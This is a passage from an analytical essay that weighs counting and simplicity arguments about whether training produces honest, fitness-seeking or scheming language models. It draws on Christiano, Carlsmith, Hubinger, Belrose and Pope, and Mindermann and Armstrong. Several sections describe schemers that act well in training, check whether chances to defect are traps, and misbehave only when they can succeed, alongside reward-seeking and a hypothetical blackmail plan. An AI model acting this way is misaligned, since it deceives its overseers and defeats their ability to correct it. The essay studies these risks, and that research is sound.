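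In practice, Christiano and colleagues recommend training many read-outs with different penalties and data, and treating an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering. Only one read-out then has to be honest. If each were an independent draw with a one in 1,024 chance of being honest, training 1,000 of them would give a 62% chance of getting at least one honest read-out. In general, k independent attempts make up for about log₂ k missing bits, so a thousand attempts would cover only about 10 bits of a 9,000-bit deficit. To close that gap, at least one of the penalties has to change which read-out training favours.

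### Testing with labellers who know less

In ordinary use, it is hard to tell which read-out a model has learned. According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common way to find out what a model knows is some version of asking it. But the honest and predictive read-outs give the same answer whenever people know the truth, and when people don't know the truth, they can't check the answer.

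In the interview with Filan, Christiano suggested creating the same gap artificially. Researchers would train a model using people who lack some expertise, then have experts grade its answers. In one variant, people who can't see would train a model to describe pictures. An honest read-out should do well on questions the labellers got wrong or could not judge, while a predictive one should repeat their mistakes.

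Such an experiment could also measure the deficit, much as the RoBERTa experiments measured the gap between surface rules and linguistic ones. Researchers would add different numbers of expert labels and record how many are needed before the model stops repeating the labellers' mistakes. The reference distribution would be the pretrained model, and the tolerance would be a limit on how often the trained model repeats those mistakes.

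The answer would probably depend on how the model represents the fact in question. If a single neuron out of 4 million tracked whether the diamond was in the vault, an honest read-out would need only about 22 bits to specify that neuron, well below Christiano's 1,000 bits for predicting a labeller. The hard cases are those where a familiar human concept corresponds to a complicated function of many neurons.

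Even a successful test would not rule out a rival generalisation, in which the model predicts what an expert would say. A language model's pretraining data probably includes much of what experts have written about what they know, so the model could pass the test this way. It would give the right answers throughout the experiment but fail on questions that experts get wrong.

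## Does it matter that unintended goals outnumber intended ones?

The honest read-out in the previous section had a handful of rivals, and Christiano could assign a length to each. Once a model is capable enough to pursue goals, the intended goal may have too many rivals to list. For example, a model whose goal was to collect stamps or make paperclips could behave well in training so that its developers would deploy it, and pursue that goal afterwards.

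Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls such a model a schemer. It performs well in training as part of a strategy for getting power later, for itself or for other AI systems. The counting argument for expecting schemers has four steps:

1. A model that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards gold coins, the goal must be gold coins, something that almost always comes with them, or the reward itself.
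2. A schemer can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the current training task, because good behaviour in training serves nearly all of them.
3. Among models that do well in training, schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

The argument covers only models that pursue goals and understand that they are in training. Scheming must also help the model achieve its goal, which it won't if training changes that goal.

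For most of this section, the intended region contains every model that is not a schemer. This is a loose tolerance, because it counts a model that cares only about its reward as intended. The two sides disagree about the reference distribution.

### Strict and hazy counting

Carlsmith calls going straight from step 3 to step 4 the strict counting argument. It treats training as equally likely to select any individual model, which he doubts is a good approximation. Suppose Bob eats out in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If he picks a restaurant at random, the chance that he eats Mexican food is 1 in 11 (3.46 bits). If he first picks one of the two cuisines at random, the chance is 1 in 2 (one bit). If he loves Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters.

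Carlsmith also gives a toy example with 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If all goals were equally likely, selecting a non-schemer goal would take 100 bits of information. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of goals, 100 steps would supply those bits, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps.

However, a training step can favour non-schemers only if scheming makes a difference to what training optimises. On data where a schemer and a non-schemer give the same answers, the reward provides no bits for choosing between them, no matter how many steps there are. Carlsmith looks for such a difference in the extra reasoning that scheming requires.

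Carlsmith gives weight to a hazy version of the counting argument. Many routes seem to lead to a model that schemes and still gets high reward, so he thinks the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. This argument uses the number of goals but doesn't calculate a probability from it. Carlsmith wouldn't give the same weight to the possibility that a model games its training to get the laboratory's staff raises, because only one peculiar goal would make it do that. He calls the argument unprincipled and admits that he may find it persuasive partly because people around him take scheming seriously.

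### Hubinger's count of bits

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk from 2022, Hubinger counts the bits needed to specify each class of model. Carlsmith notes that simplicity here means the length of the code for the model's algorithm. Hubinger compares three classes, all of which behave perfectly in training:

- The first has the developers' objective written into it.
- The second has a pointer to a source of instructions, such as a particular person's wishes, and follows whatever it finds there.
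- The third has a long-term goal of its own and plays along.

He assumes that all three classes need the same world model and the same procedure for finding good plans, so these don't affect the comparison. The first class has to specify the whole objective, and the second needs a pointer precise enough never to go wrong in training. The third needs only the simplest long-term goal, whose length stays the same however complicated the developers' objective becomes.

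This compares only the simplest member of each class, so the number of goals doesn't affect the result. Hubinger took that number into account in an online reply to Belrose and Pope. Suppose the simplest aligned objective takes *a* bits to specify. A scheming objective takes *l* bits to make it a long-term goal and another *b* bits to specify which one. Each scheming goal may be longer than the aligned objective, but there are 2^*b* of them, so the class as a whole has probability 2^−*l*. Scheming is therefore more probable whenever *l* is less than *a*.

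With invented values of *a* = 50, *l* = 30 and *b* = 40, the result depends on what else one assumes:

| Assumption | Probability of intended region | Probability of scheming | Missing bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one scheming goal is possible | 2^−50 | 2^−70 | Almost 0 |
| Every setting of the 40 bits gives a working scheming goal | 2^−50 | 2^−30 | 20 |
| Only one setting in 2^25 does | 2^−50 | 2^−55 | 0.04 |
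| Every setting does, but 2^20 different 50-bit objectives are acceptable | 2^−30 | 2^−30 | 1 |

The last row reflects an objection from another participant in the discussion. Many objectives might track the reward closely enough to do well in training without being long-term goals, and some might be safe enough in practice even if they aren't exactly what the developers wanted. Hubinger agreed that his simple version leaves these out. Accepting goals that are close enough to the intended one therefore raises the count on the intended side, just as the wide choice of goals raises it on the scheming side.

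In the talk, Hubinger says that we are "some number of bits underwater", but he doesn't claim to know the number. If it is 10, training several models might be enough to close the gap, but if it is 10,000, developers may have to change training fundamentally.

He makes a separate argument that depends more on the path of training than on counting goals. Early on, a model picks up rough goals such as going after coins. Refining such a goal until it matches the developers' objective takes many small steps with diminishing returns, whereas stretching it into a long-term goal takes one short step, after which a model that understands its training has a reason to behave perfectly. As evidence that paths can matter, the talk cites copies of the language model BERT that generalised very differently after fine-tuning on identical data. If paths matter a lot, the number of possible goals is weaker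 evidence about the result.

### The same argument about overfitting

In their AI Optimists essay, Belrose and Pope argue that the same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that trained networks should overfit. A network that generalises has to implement a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on unseen inputs. Overfitting networks are therefore more numerous, so by this reasoning training should produce one. For the four-digit addition task, this count would make good generalisation practically impossible, but the networks did generalise.

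The essay cites work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad functions. They rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data while still fitting the training set. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing scores 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on the same test, even though many of the bad networks lay close to the one it found.

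Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome the same probability when there is no known reason to favour one. The results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we apply the principle to a die's six faces, each has a probability of one in six, but if we apply it to the angles at which the die could come to rest, we would expect it to balance on a corner as readily as it lies flat. They make the same objection to the hazy version of the argument, since there also seem to be lots of ways to overfit. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

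Carlsmith replies by returning to Bob, who this time chooses between a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and plays golf. A guess based on numbers would have been wrong, but that is a poor reason to drop the guess that he eats at one of the town's thousand Chinese restaurants. A better reason would be a fact about Bob's taste that covers both choices. Similarly, the absence of overfitting is evidence against schemers only if training favours some property that schemers lack, and Carlsmith asks what that property is. Consistency between training and test data doesn't fit, because a schemer pursues the same goal on both. Simplicity might, but Hubinger's argument is itself about whether schemers are simple.

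### What to count

Hubinger argues that Belrose and Pope counted functions when they should have counted the models that implement them. Suppose every model is a string of 1,000 bits. A general rule takes 100 bits and the other 900 do nothing, so 2^900 strings implement it. Memorising the training data takes 200 bits, and the other 800 fix the answers to unseen inputs, so there are 2^800 different memorising functions and one general function. If we count functions, selecting the general one takes about 800 bits of information beyond the training data. But each memorising function has only one string, so the strings that implement the general rule outnumber those that memorise by 2^100 to 1.

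So a counting argument can predict that networks generalise, if it counts the ways of writing each function down. Hubinger goes further and argues that the same bias that prevents overfitting makes scheming likely, because scheming is a short strategy that fits a lot of data.

Belrose responded that giving exponentially more probability to short programs is a substantive claim about what training favours, and so is no longer indifference. She also objected that deep learning adjusts the parameters of a network whose size and running time are fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths.

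The overfitting example refutes a uniform count over functions, but not Hubinger's weighted count. The argument from the weighted count depends on the weights, though, so it needs values of *a* and *l* for real networks. Hubinger calls the simplicity prior a reasonable first approximation, but he gives no such values in his reply.

A better candidate for the weighting is the probability that random parameters produce a given function. Mingard and colleagues estimated this probability for small networks. Several people in the discussion, including Hubinger, would be happy to count over parameters, but Hubinger doesn't think anyone understands parameters well enough to do it effectively. For a language model, it would mean estimating what share of the parameter settings that fit the training data produce schemers, which also requires a way to recognise a schemer.

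### Two policies that pass the same test

Held-out data reveals overfitting quickly. A network that had memorised its training set of addition problems would get nearly every new problem wrong, so each new problem is a discriminating example. Success on held-out data is therefore strong evidence that training favours rules that keep working on similar inputs.

Good performance on held-out data is much weaker evidence against schemers. A schemer that misbehaves only when it is likely to succeed gives the same answers as an honest model on ordinary test inputs. Even if it misbehaved on one ordinary input in a million, a test set of 10,000 would have only a 1% chance of containing such an input. The CoinRun agents were far too simple to scheme, but testing them on new levels did not reveal their unintended goal either, because they did well as long as the coin stayed at the right-hand end.

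Belrose and Pope also offer evidence about inductive bias that bears more directly on scheming. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could get away with something. This is the kind of property Carlsmith asked for, and he considers it a more promising line of argument than the philosophy of indifference. How much this evidence counts against schemers depends on whether the signs are still subtle once the network has processed its input. If the network already computes something like "nobody is checking this", a small change in how it uses that result could produce a large change in behaviour.

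Hubinger pointed to the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which he and his colleagues trained language models to behave deceptively and then gave them safety training. The safety training removed the behaviour from small models but not from large ones. Another participant answered that the researchers had trained the behaviour in deliberately, so its persistence is little evidence of whether training would produce it without anyone intending it. This objection seems right, because the counting argument depends on training favouring deceptive policies, and the experiments show only that large networks can hold them.

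### Whether there is a goal to count

All these counts assume that a model has a goal that could be replaced without changing the model's abilities. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces models like this. A planner that works equally well for any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current goal, and it can't take shortcuts suited to its actual tasks. They think "goal" is usually just a convenient description of a bundle of habits.

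Even an explicit internal objective might not control what a system does. In one thought experiment, a hospital planner asks a language model for many treatment plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Asking for more plans would turn up odd ones that the classifier happens to rate well, such as cleaning the operating theatre constantly and never operating. It wouldn't lead to schemes such as blackmailing the hospital's administrators into cancelling all surgery.

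If they are right, the *b* bits in Hubinger's calculation cannot vary freely. Changing the goal would mean changing thousands of habits, many of which training preserves because they earn reward.

Carlsmith agrees that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis for models that have goals only in this thin sense. But people buy plane tickets because they want to go to New York, and a model that plans that explicitly has a goal in a stronger sense. His argument already assumes such models, so doubts about goals reduce the number of systems it applies to but don't refute it for the rest. Another participant noted that evolution also shaped whole organisms at once, yet they ended up highly modular.

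### The cost of extra reasoning

Unlike other models, a schemer must work out that good behaviour serves its goal and keep checking whether a chance to act on that goal is real or a test. Carlsmith expects the checking to be the harder part, and compares it to planning a theft in a police state where officers constantly set traps. A schemer that checks too little gets caught, but excessive checking leaves less computation for its assigned task.

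To estimate how much computation deciding to play along would take, he imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs just under 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If the decision takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the computation. He thinks this probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, which he estimates would save at most a millionth of the parameters.

Comparing these two percentages requires a rate for converting computation into description length, and different rates give opposite answers. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. On that measure, running for 0.1% longer adds only 0.0014 bits, so a goal even one bit shorter would more than offset the extra computation that scheming requires.

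The crossover formula from the experiments on shortcuts gives another way to weigh simplicity against lost computation. Suppose scheming takes 1,000 fewer bits to describe, but the computation it uses makes the model's answers slightly worse, which increases the loss by 0.0001 bits per training example. After 10 million examples, the added loss cancels the 1,000-bit advantage. If the lost computation doesn't affect the answers, no amount of data will cancel it. The argument therefore depends on whether the extra reasoning lowers performance during training, which we can't determine from the percentage of computation it uses.

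Carlsmith lists several reasons why it might not. A model could do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task, or store the conclusion in memory instead of repeating the reasoning. Training may also be too imprecise to respond to differences this small.

Developers could try to make scheming harder by limiting a model's computation, or by setting traps that take more thought to detect. Hubinger expects that a general preference for speed would reduce performance too much. In translation experiments he discusses, the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data.

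### What a 25% chance means in bits

Carlsmith puts the probability of substantial scheming at about 25% for a model that is goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat better than human level, and that developers have trained with roughly current methods on varied long-term tasks. The chance of landing in the intended region is then 75%, which leaves 0.42 bits missing, far fewer than Hubinger's 10 or 10,000.

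But the 25% is a degree of belief and may average over very different possibilities. Suppose there is a 75% chance that training never produces schemers, and a 25% chance that it favours them by 10,000 bits. The average still gives 0.42 bits, yet a 10-bit remedy would be unnecessary in the first case and far too small in the second. The estimates from Carlsmith and from Belrose and Pope are therefore better read as expressing uncertainty about which possibility is true than as measuring how much information developers must supply.

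### Predicting motives from what training selects

Later work has mostly moved away from counting goals. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes an approach that starts from the selection process and asks which patterns of thought lead to actions that get those same patterns selected. Three kinds do so equally well:

- Fitness-seekers aim at being selected, or at something close to it such as reward.
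- Schemers aim at being selected because it serves some further long-term goal.
- Kludges are collections of narrower drives, such as flattering users or writing code that passes only the known tests, that together earn high reward.

If one way of behaving earns the most reward, all three behave that way in training and differ only afterwards.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) attributes the choice among them to "implicit priors", meaning inductive biases. Fitness-seekers and schemers are both simple in that a single goal covers every situation. But a schemer also needs a mechanism for abandoning good behaviour once it stops serving the long-term goal. Training never uses that mechanism, so the model may lose it and become a fitness-seeker. This argument resembles the speed argument, and it counts against schemers however many long-term goals there are.

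A fitness-seeker falls inside this section's loose intended region but outside a tighter one containing only models that do what their developers want. The tighter region may matter more at present. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, the misalignment in current models is still somewhat incoherent but looks increasingly like fitness-seeking. The selection approach also has a large gap, because it ignores how a model's motives might change as the model reflects on them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that this could turn out to be the main influence.

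*Physics of RL* expresses part of the approach in equations. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about how to get reward and those that rely on task-specific skills. Suppose the first kind succeeds 60% of the time and the second 40%. Reinforcement learning then makes reward-seeking more common, but it also improves the task-specific skills, which may catch up before reward-seeking becomes dominant.

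The variety of tasks can determine whether reward-seeking or task-specific skills come to dominate. If reward-seeking carries over from one task to another and specific skills don't, every kind of task strengthens reward-seeking, while each skill has to improve separately. In the simulations, a model that rarely reasoned about reward at the start needed more varied training before reward-seeking became dominant. That starting rate replaces the number of goals used in the counting argument, and researchers can estimate it by sampling a model's reasoning before training begins. The equations rest on strong simplifications and still need testing. *Physics of RL* suggests testing them with small language models in which researchers can measure, or even set, each of these quantities.

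## Where is the argument that intended behaviour is simple weakest?

A capable language model can already explain what honesty is and tell helpful answers from unhelpful ones. If training only has to attach the model's goal to a concept it already has, the intended goal may take very few bits to specify, even if there are many other possible goals.

### Pointing at a concept

Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments*, part of his report on schemers, makes two estimates of how few parameters are involved. The first estimates the space a concept takes up. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the model.

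The second estimate is of how much information a goal adds once the model has the concept. A model needs to understand honesty and reward to do well in training, whatever its own goal is. A model that pursues honesty therefore only needs a pointer that marks the existing concept as its goal, not a second copy of the concept. Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2^50 concepts (about 10^15) that could serve as goals. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept a distinct pointer, so an efficient set of pointers averages at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a 50-bit pointer takes up one twenty-billionth of the model. It is also far shorter than the 10,000 bits that Christiano assumed for an honest read-out.

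Carlsmith uses these figures to argue that schemers gain little from having simpler goals. The figures also support a more hopeful argument, that intended behaviour is simple given what the model already knows. This argument's reference distribution takes the model's concepts as given and assigns probability 2^−L to a goal with an L-bit pointer. Until the discussion of tolerance below, the intended region contains only the intended goal, not near misses.

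*Alignment By Default*, an online essay, gives a reason to expect useful concepts to be easy to pick out. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain the trees, but identifying them would take a long description. Trained neural networks, however, often have a single neuron or direction of activity that responds to trees. The essay's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of whatever information about a tree still matters far away from it. Noise wipes out the effects of the molecules' exact positions over that distance, so a network with limited capacity keeps the summary and drops the rest. The essay gives a 70% chance that networks trained to predict will represent human values in a similarly simple way.

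### The size of the genome

Another argument for simplicity is that whatever people are born with that leads them to their values has to fit into about 3 billion base pairs of DNA. Each base pair has four possible values, so storing the genome takes about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Asimov Press' *How Much Information is in DNA?* warns that "bit" has several definitions, of which storage space is the simplest, and that the choice matters a lot for DNA.

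*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* uses the size of the genome as an upper bound on the complexity of human values. With the genomes of people and their crops, some basic chemistry and unlimited computing power, one could simulate whole societies and study what they value. Much of the genome probably has little to do with values, so the bound might be ten or a hundred times too high. Someone with less computing power would need a longer description, and the essay's estimates range from 10^8 to 10^12 bytes, or about 0.8 billion to 8 trillion bits. The top of the range allows for 10,000 long books on subjects such as medicine and sociology.

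Even the low end of that range is 16 million times 50 bits, because the reference distribution no longer includes a trained model. One reader of the essay commented that human values are much less complex given a snapshot of the internet, and that this lower figure is more relevant for models trained on such data.

The genome bound also doesn't show that the intended goal is simpler than its closest rivals. A goal of doing what people say they value can use the same simulated people as a goal of doing what they actually value, so the 6 billion bits cancel, as the trillion-bit world model did in Christiano's example. The comparison then depends on the length of the pointer to values within the simulation, which we can't work out from the size of the genome.

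The genome may never contain such a pointer. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that concepts such as death or family form through learning, at places in the brain that the genome can't specify in advance. But it can attach a reward to signals at fixed places, such as a pattern from the eye that resembles a cute face. The essay infers that values come from fairly simple built-in circuits combined with learning.

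That would make the recipe for human values short, but a recipe differs from a pointer because its result depends on the experience that goes into it. Someone who copied the recipe into a machine would also have to supply something like a human childhood.

Some commenters on the essay think the genome does pick out learned concepts, by using proxies. A crude built-in detector responds to roughly the right thing early in life, and a learned concept that matches it then takes over. Imprinting in birds works this way, and it can fail as a shortcut does, since a gosling that hatches in front of a person may follow the person.

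### Deference as a simpler target

Developers might avoid specifying human values by aiming for a model that follows instructions and accepts correction. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites the essay *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Hubinger's comparison of model classes included models of this kind.

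A model that defers to Alice needs fewer bits in advance than one that acts on her values without asking. Suppose her values determine the answers to 10,000 yes/no questions that the training data leave open, with either answer equally likely. The model that doesn't ask needs all 10,000 bits in advance, whereas the deferring model can get each bit from Alice when the question comes up.

Deferring to Alice only works for questions that the model recognises as hers to decide. If it designs a chair she dislikes, she can tell it so afterwards. But if it is wrong about what counts as a correction from her, it may not recognise her attempts to fix that mistake. The rule for deferring therefore has to be right from the start, even if almost nothing else does.

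The rule "do what Alice wants" requires the same behaviour as "do what messages from Alice's account request" and "do whatever leads Alice to press the approve button", as long as nobody steals the account and the model can't manipulate her. The rule about the account might have the shortest description of the three. Deferring to Alice greatly reduces the number of questions that developers must settle in advance, but it doesn't make the intended rule shorter than the alternatives.

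### Fifty bits as odds

Under the prior 2^−L, a goal that takes 50 more bits to specify than its rival starts with odds of 2^50 to 1 against it, or about 10^15 to 1, even if those bits are only one twenty-billionth of the model's capacity. Whether the odds or the share of capacity matters depends on why training favours simple goals.

Carlsmith finds it most convincing that training favours simpler goals because they free parameters for other uses, which increases the reward. On this account, the right measure is the share of the model's capacity that a goal uses, and the intended goal's disadvantage is tiny, because fifty extra parameters in a trillion would hardly change the reward. On the other account, which Mingard and colleagues' experiments support for small networks, each extra bit needed to describe a goal roughly halves the chance that training selects it. Carlsmith mentions their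 work but doesn't assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity. Nobody has measured which account is more accurate for the goals of a large language model.

The second account has the odd implication that if "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training a model to collect gold coins could produce one with that goal, even if hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith doubts this, and notes that most stories about schemers involve goals more closely connected to the training. He adds that concepts that matter in training may be easier to turn into goals. That would favour the intended goal, but also the goal of getting reward.

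If labels are right 90% of the time, each discriminating example supplies an average of 2.54 bits, as in the first section, so about 20 of them would close a 50-bit gap, which corresponds to odds of about 10^15 to 1. If the rival also has a long pointer, say 45 bits, the gap is only 5 bits and two examples are enough. But if the rival agrees with the intended behaviour throughout training, the data contain no discriminating examples and cannot close even a 5-bit gap.

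### What an average leaves out

Carlsmith notes that his figure of 50 bits applies to the intended goal only if the goal's pointer is of roughly average length. The pointer to a particular concept can be much shorter or longer than average.

Suppose the model's code for pointers gives half the probability to 1,024 common concepts and half to the remaining 2^50 or so. A common concept then takes 11 bits, one for the group and ten to pick a concept within it, and any other concept takes about 51. If only one of the intended concept and its rival is common, the goal that uses the common one has an advantage of about 40 bits. The average over all concepts is about 51 bits whichever one is common, so it doesn't show which goal has the advantage.

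A more detailed example in Carlsmith's essay has the same problem. He imagines a database of concepts in which "pleasure" is at location 15 and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, is at location 125,355. He says the second location takes "a few more bits" to specify. If a pointer to location n takes log₂ n bits, the difference is about 13 bits, which corresponds to odds of more than 8,000 to 1.

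Carlsmith then puts the goal the developers specified at location 12,634 and supposes that some goals leading to scheming are among the first 100. If all of the first 100 lead to scheming, their combined probability is about 65,500 times that of the specified goal, and 16 bits are missing. He warns against relying on the database picture, and nobody knows where real concepts would be in it. The calculation still shows that differences too small to matter as a share of capacity can decide the outcome under a simplicity prior.

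The choice of language could also change the result. The whole pointer is only about 50 bits long, while Kolmogorov expected description lengths in reasonable languages to differ by up to hundreds of bits. Carlsmith says he isn't sure when such differences matter. He often prefers to count the parameters the network uses, which avoids choosing a language, but he leaves open how to measure that.

One could define the simpler goal as the one that training is more likely to produce, a notion Carlsmith calls "trivial simplicity". But then the claim that training favours the intended goal because it is simple would be circular.

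### Good, called good and rated good

A more serious difficulty is that a model rich enough to have the concept "good" also has many similar concepts. An answer to a medical question is good if it helps the patient, called good if people would praise it, and rated good if the person grading it would give it a high score. The three concepts usually apply to the same answers, but they differ when a wrong answer is convincing enough to fool both the patient and the grader.

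Pointers to concepts such as "good" and "rated good" may be almost equally long, since a model that predicts human writing needs all of them. Having the concept "good" is therefore little evidence that training will select it over "rated good".

*Alignment By Default* discusses a version of this problem in which the closest rival is a model of the process that collected the data. It describes a hopeful case in which the learner finds the concept of human values first and the data are too noisy to reveal the difference between the two. This requires data good enough to lead the learner to human values but too poor to lead it to the collection process, and the essay acknowledges that such data may not exist.

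We can estimate how narrow this window is. Suppose the pointer to "good" is 50 bits shorter than the pointer to "rated good", which is generous, and graders make predictable mistakes on one label in 1,000. As in the chair-counting example, "good" then needs an extra 0.0114 bits per label to account for the mistakes. These extra bits cancel the 50-bit advantage after about 4,400 labels, of which four or five are wrong. After a million labels, the total description using "rated good" is about 11,350 bits shorter.

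If graders made predictable mistakes only once in a million labels, the lead would last for about 2.3 million labels. The 9,000-bit lead imagined for Christiano's honest read-out would last for 789,000 labels even at the higher error rate. Short pointers specify the intended goal in few bits, but they also limit the lead it can have over its rivals, so very few systematic errors are enough to cancel that lead.

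The essay estimates a 10–20% chance that training selects human values in this way, assuming the network already represents them simply. Its overall estimate is about 10%, which corresponds to 3.3 missing bits. Like Carlsmith's 25% for scheming, this is a degree of belief, not a measurement. The most likely failure, according to the essay, is a system that training has optimised to appear to work.

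### Flaws in the concept itself

Even a pointer to the right concept picks out only the model's version of it. The model learned that version from its training text, so it may differ from what people mean in situations the text doesn't cover.

A model that plans is especially likely to run into such errors, because it looks for actions that score highly on the concept. Suppose the model's concept of "helpful" wrongly gives the top score to one plan in 100,000. Developers who inspect 100 random plans have a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A planner that searches a million plans will find about ten bad plans, and may rank them above all the good ones. The harm depends on the kind of mistake in the concept. In the hospital planner that Belrose and Pope imagined, the bad plans were merely odd.

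The pointer's length doesn't include the bits needed to correct the concept. If a correction applies to one rare kind of situation out of a million, identifying that kind takes about 20 bits, and specifying the right behaviour takes further bits.

There may also be no definite concept of human values to point at. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* expects "what this agent values" to be a natural abstraction in any model that represents other agents, but adds that people may be too incoherent and philosophically confused for their values to be anything concrete. In that case, an indirect pointer might have to do.

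### Separating what people want from their mistakes

A model could also infer what people want from what they do (inverse reinforcement learning). *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) showed that a preference for short descriptions is not enough to make this possible. The paper uses the short-program prior as its reference distribution, without a pretrained model.

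They model a person as a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns a reward into actions. Together these produce the person's policy, which is what the person would do in every situation. But many different pairs of reward and planner produce the same policy. Suppose Alice always orders cake, although she wants to lose weight.

| What Alice wants | How she chooses |
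|---|---|
| To lose weight | She gives in to temptation (the intended pair) |
| To gain weight | She makes the opposite mistakes |
| To do exactly what she does | She always picks the action with the highest reward |
| To avoid doing what she does | She always picks the action with the lowest reward |
| Nothing | She follows her policy whatever the reward is |

All five pairs predict the same orders, so watching Alice order more food can't distinguish them. Mindermann and Armstrong call the last three degenerate, and prove that they are among the simplest pairs:

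1. Take the shortest program that produces any pair compatible with the policy.
2. Run that pair to get the policy.
3. Build a degenerate pair from the policy, which takes only a short extra program. For instance, the reward can be 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.

If the extra program takes at most c bits, every degenerate pair is within c bits of the shortest possible. Reversing both the reward and the planner of the intended pair gives the pair in the second row of the table, which has nearly the same length as the pair in the first. The proof applies to languages in which these steps are short. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that one could rig a language to write the intended pair as "0".

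They conjecture, but don't prove, that the intended pair is longer than the degenerate ones. One reason they give is that the intended pair has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also note that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and even for the same person over time. Finally, people have long tried to find a simple way of deriving preferences from behaviour, and nobody has succeeded.

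### The reply, and how many bits it leaves missing

A reply published online objects that these reasons show only that the intended pair is complex, not that it is more complex than the simplest way to produce the policy. The intended pair might be that simplest way, because people might really work by wanting things and pursuing them imperfectly. The shortest program for a degenerate pair would then contain the intended pair plus a little more, so the intended pair would have the shortest program of all.

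The reply also argues that the same reasoning would rule out physics. We could describe the universe as a void together with a law that lists every event. This description would be only slightly longer than the shortest one using real laws and initial conditions, yet most people think simplicity helps physicists find the real laws.

One of the paper's two authors answered that physicists mainly want to predict events, which corresponds to predicting Alice's orders. Dividing her policy into wants and mistakes is a further step. The intended pair also specifies which of her actions are mistakes, and the policy alone may not contain that information. He agreed that two bits would be enough to rule out the degenerate pairs, but he expected other pairs almost as bad to take their place until the developers had in effect written out the intended pair by hand.

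Another participant put it in terms of numbers. If N pairs have about the same complexity as the intended one, the chance that the intended pair is the simplest is only about 1/N. With made-up lengths, the different positions lead to very different numbers of missing bits:

| Assumption | Missing bits |
|---|---|
| The intended pair is the shortest, and four rivals are each 5 bits longer | 0.17 |
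| Only the intended pair and its reverse are possible, and they are equally long | 1 |
| The intended pair has 1,023 rivals of equal length | 10 |
| Saying which actions are mistakes makes it 200 bits longer than a single rival | 200 |

The reply is right that the paper leaves open which row is closest to the truth. Its author doesn't believe the first row either. He suspects that the simplest account of a brain won't divide neatly into a planner and a reward, so people would have to argue about which parts to respect and which to treat as errors.

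The theorem weakens the genome argument more than the pointer argument. A simulation of people reproduces their behaviour but doesn't specify which parts reflect what they want and which are mistakes. A language model is also trained on people's own judgements about this, such as "I'd be exercising if I were more sensible". Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people share assumptions about preferences that go beyond simplicity, and a pretrained model may have learned these. One suggestion in later discussion was to tell the model to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. A 15-token instruction takes at most 250 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000.

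Such an instruction still depends on when the model should believe what people say about themselves. "What Alice wants" and "what people would say Alice wants" are another pair of similar generalisations, and they can't always be told apart using the psychology research.

### How many situations have to go right

The intended region shrinks as the number of inputs the model must handle correctly increases. How fast it shrinks depends on whether the errors are related. Suppose developers care about a million situations that the training data don't settle, and a model that fits the data has a 99.9% chance of handling any given one correctly.

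| What determines the model's behaviour | Missing bits if every situation must go right |
|---|---|
| A separate rule for each situation | 1,443 |
| 100 concepts that succeed or fail independently, each covering 10,000 situations | 0.14 |
| One concept covering all the situations | 0.0014 |

The pointer argument in effect assumes the case in the last row. If one concept determines behaviour everywhere, covering more situations takes no extra information. But if the concept splits into separate judgements in unfamiliar situations, the first row becomes more relevant.

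Tolerance for error matters as much as the number of situations. A model with a million separate rules would make about 1,000 errors, so if the developers can accept any 2,000 errors, almost no bits are missing. Whether the errors are acceptable depends on which ones they are. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* gives the example of a doctor who has memorised 99.99% of a medical textbook but believes that strychnine cures colds. The essay argues that most of the information about human values concerns less important matters, so a model that is 99.9% right could still be good enough if it gets the basics right. That is plausible if the errors are random, but less reassuring if the model searches for plans that exploit them.

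The essay's range of estimates shows how much less information may be needed when the tolerance is loose. Its low estimate of 10^8 bytes is based partly on the books a zookeeper would need. That estimate corresponds to a future that suits people about as well as zoos suit animals, which almost no developer would call the intended behaviour.

The number of people and aims also limits the argument. Aran Nayebi models alignment as several agents, including people, trying to reach approximate agreement on a set of objectives. He proves that once there are enough agents or objectives, the agents must communicate a substantial amount, however rational they are and however much computing power they have. He concludes that developers must reduce or prioritise the objectives. His result concerns communication between agents, so we can't add it to the length of a pointer, but it is still a reason to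 doubt that a single short pointer to "all human values" could be enough.
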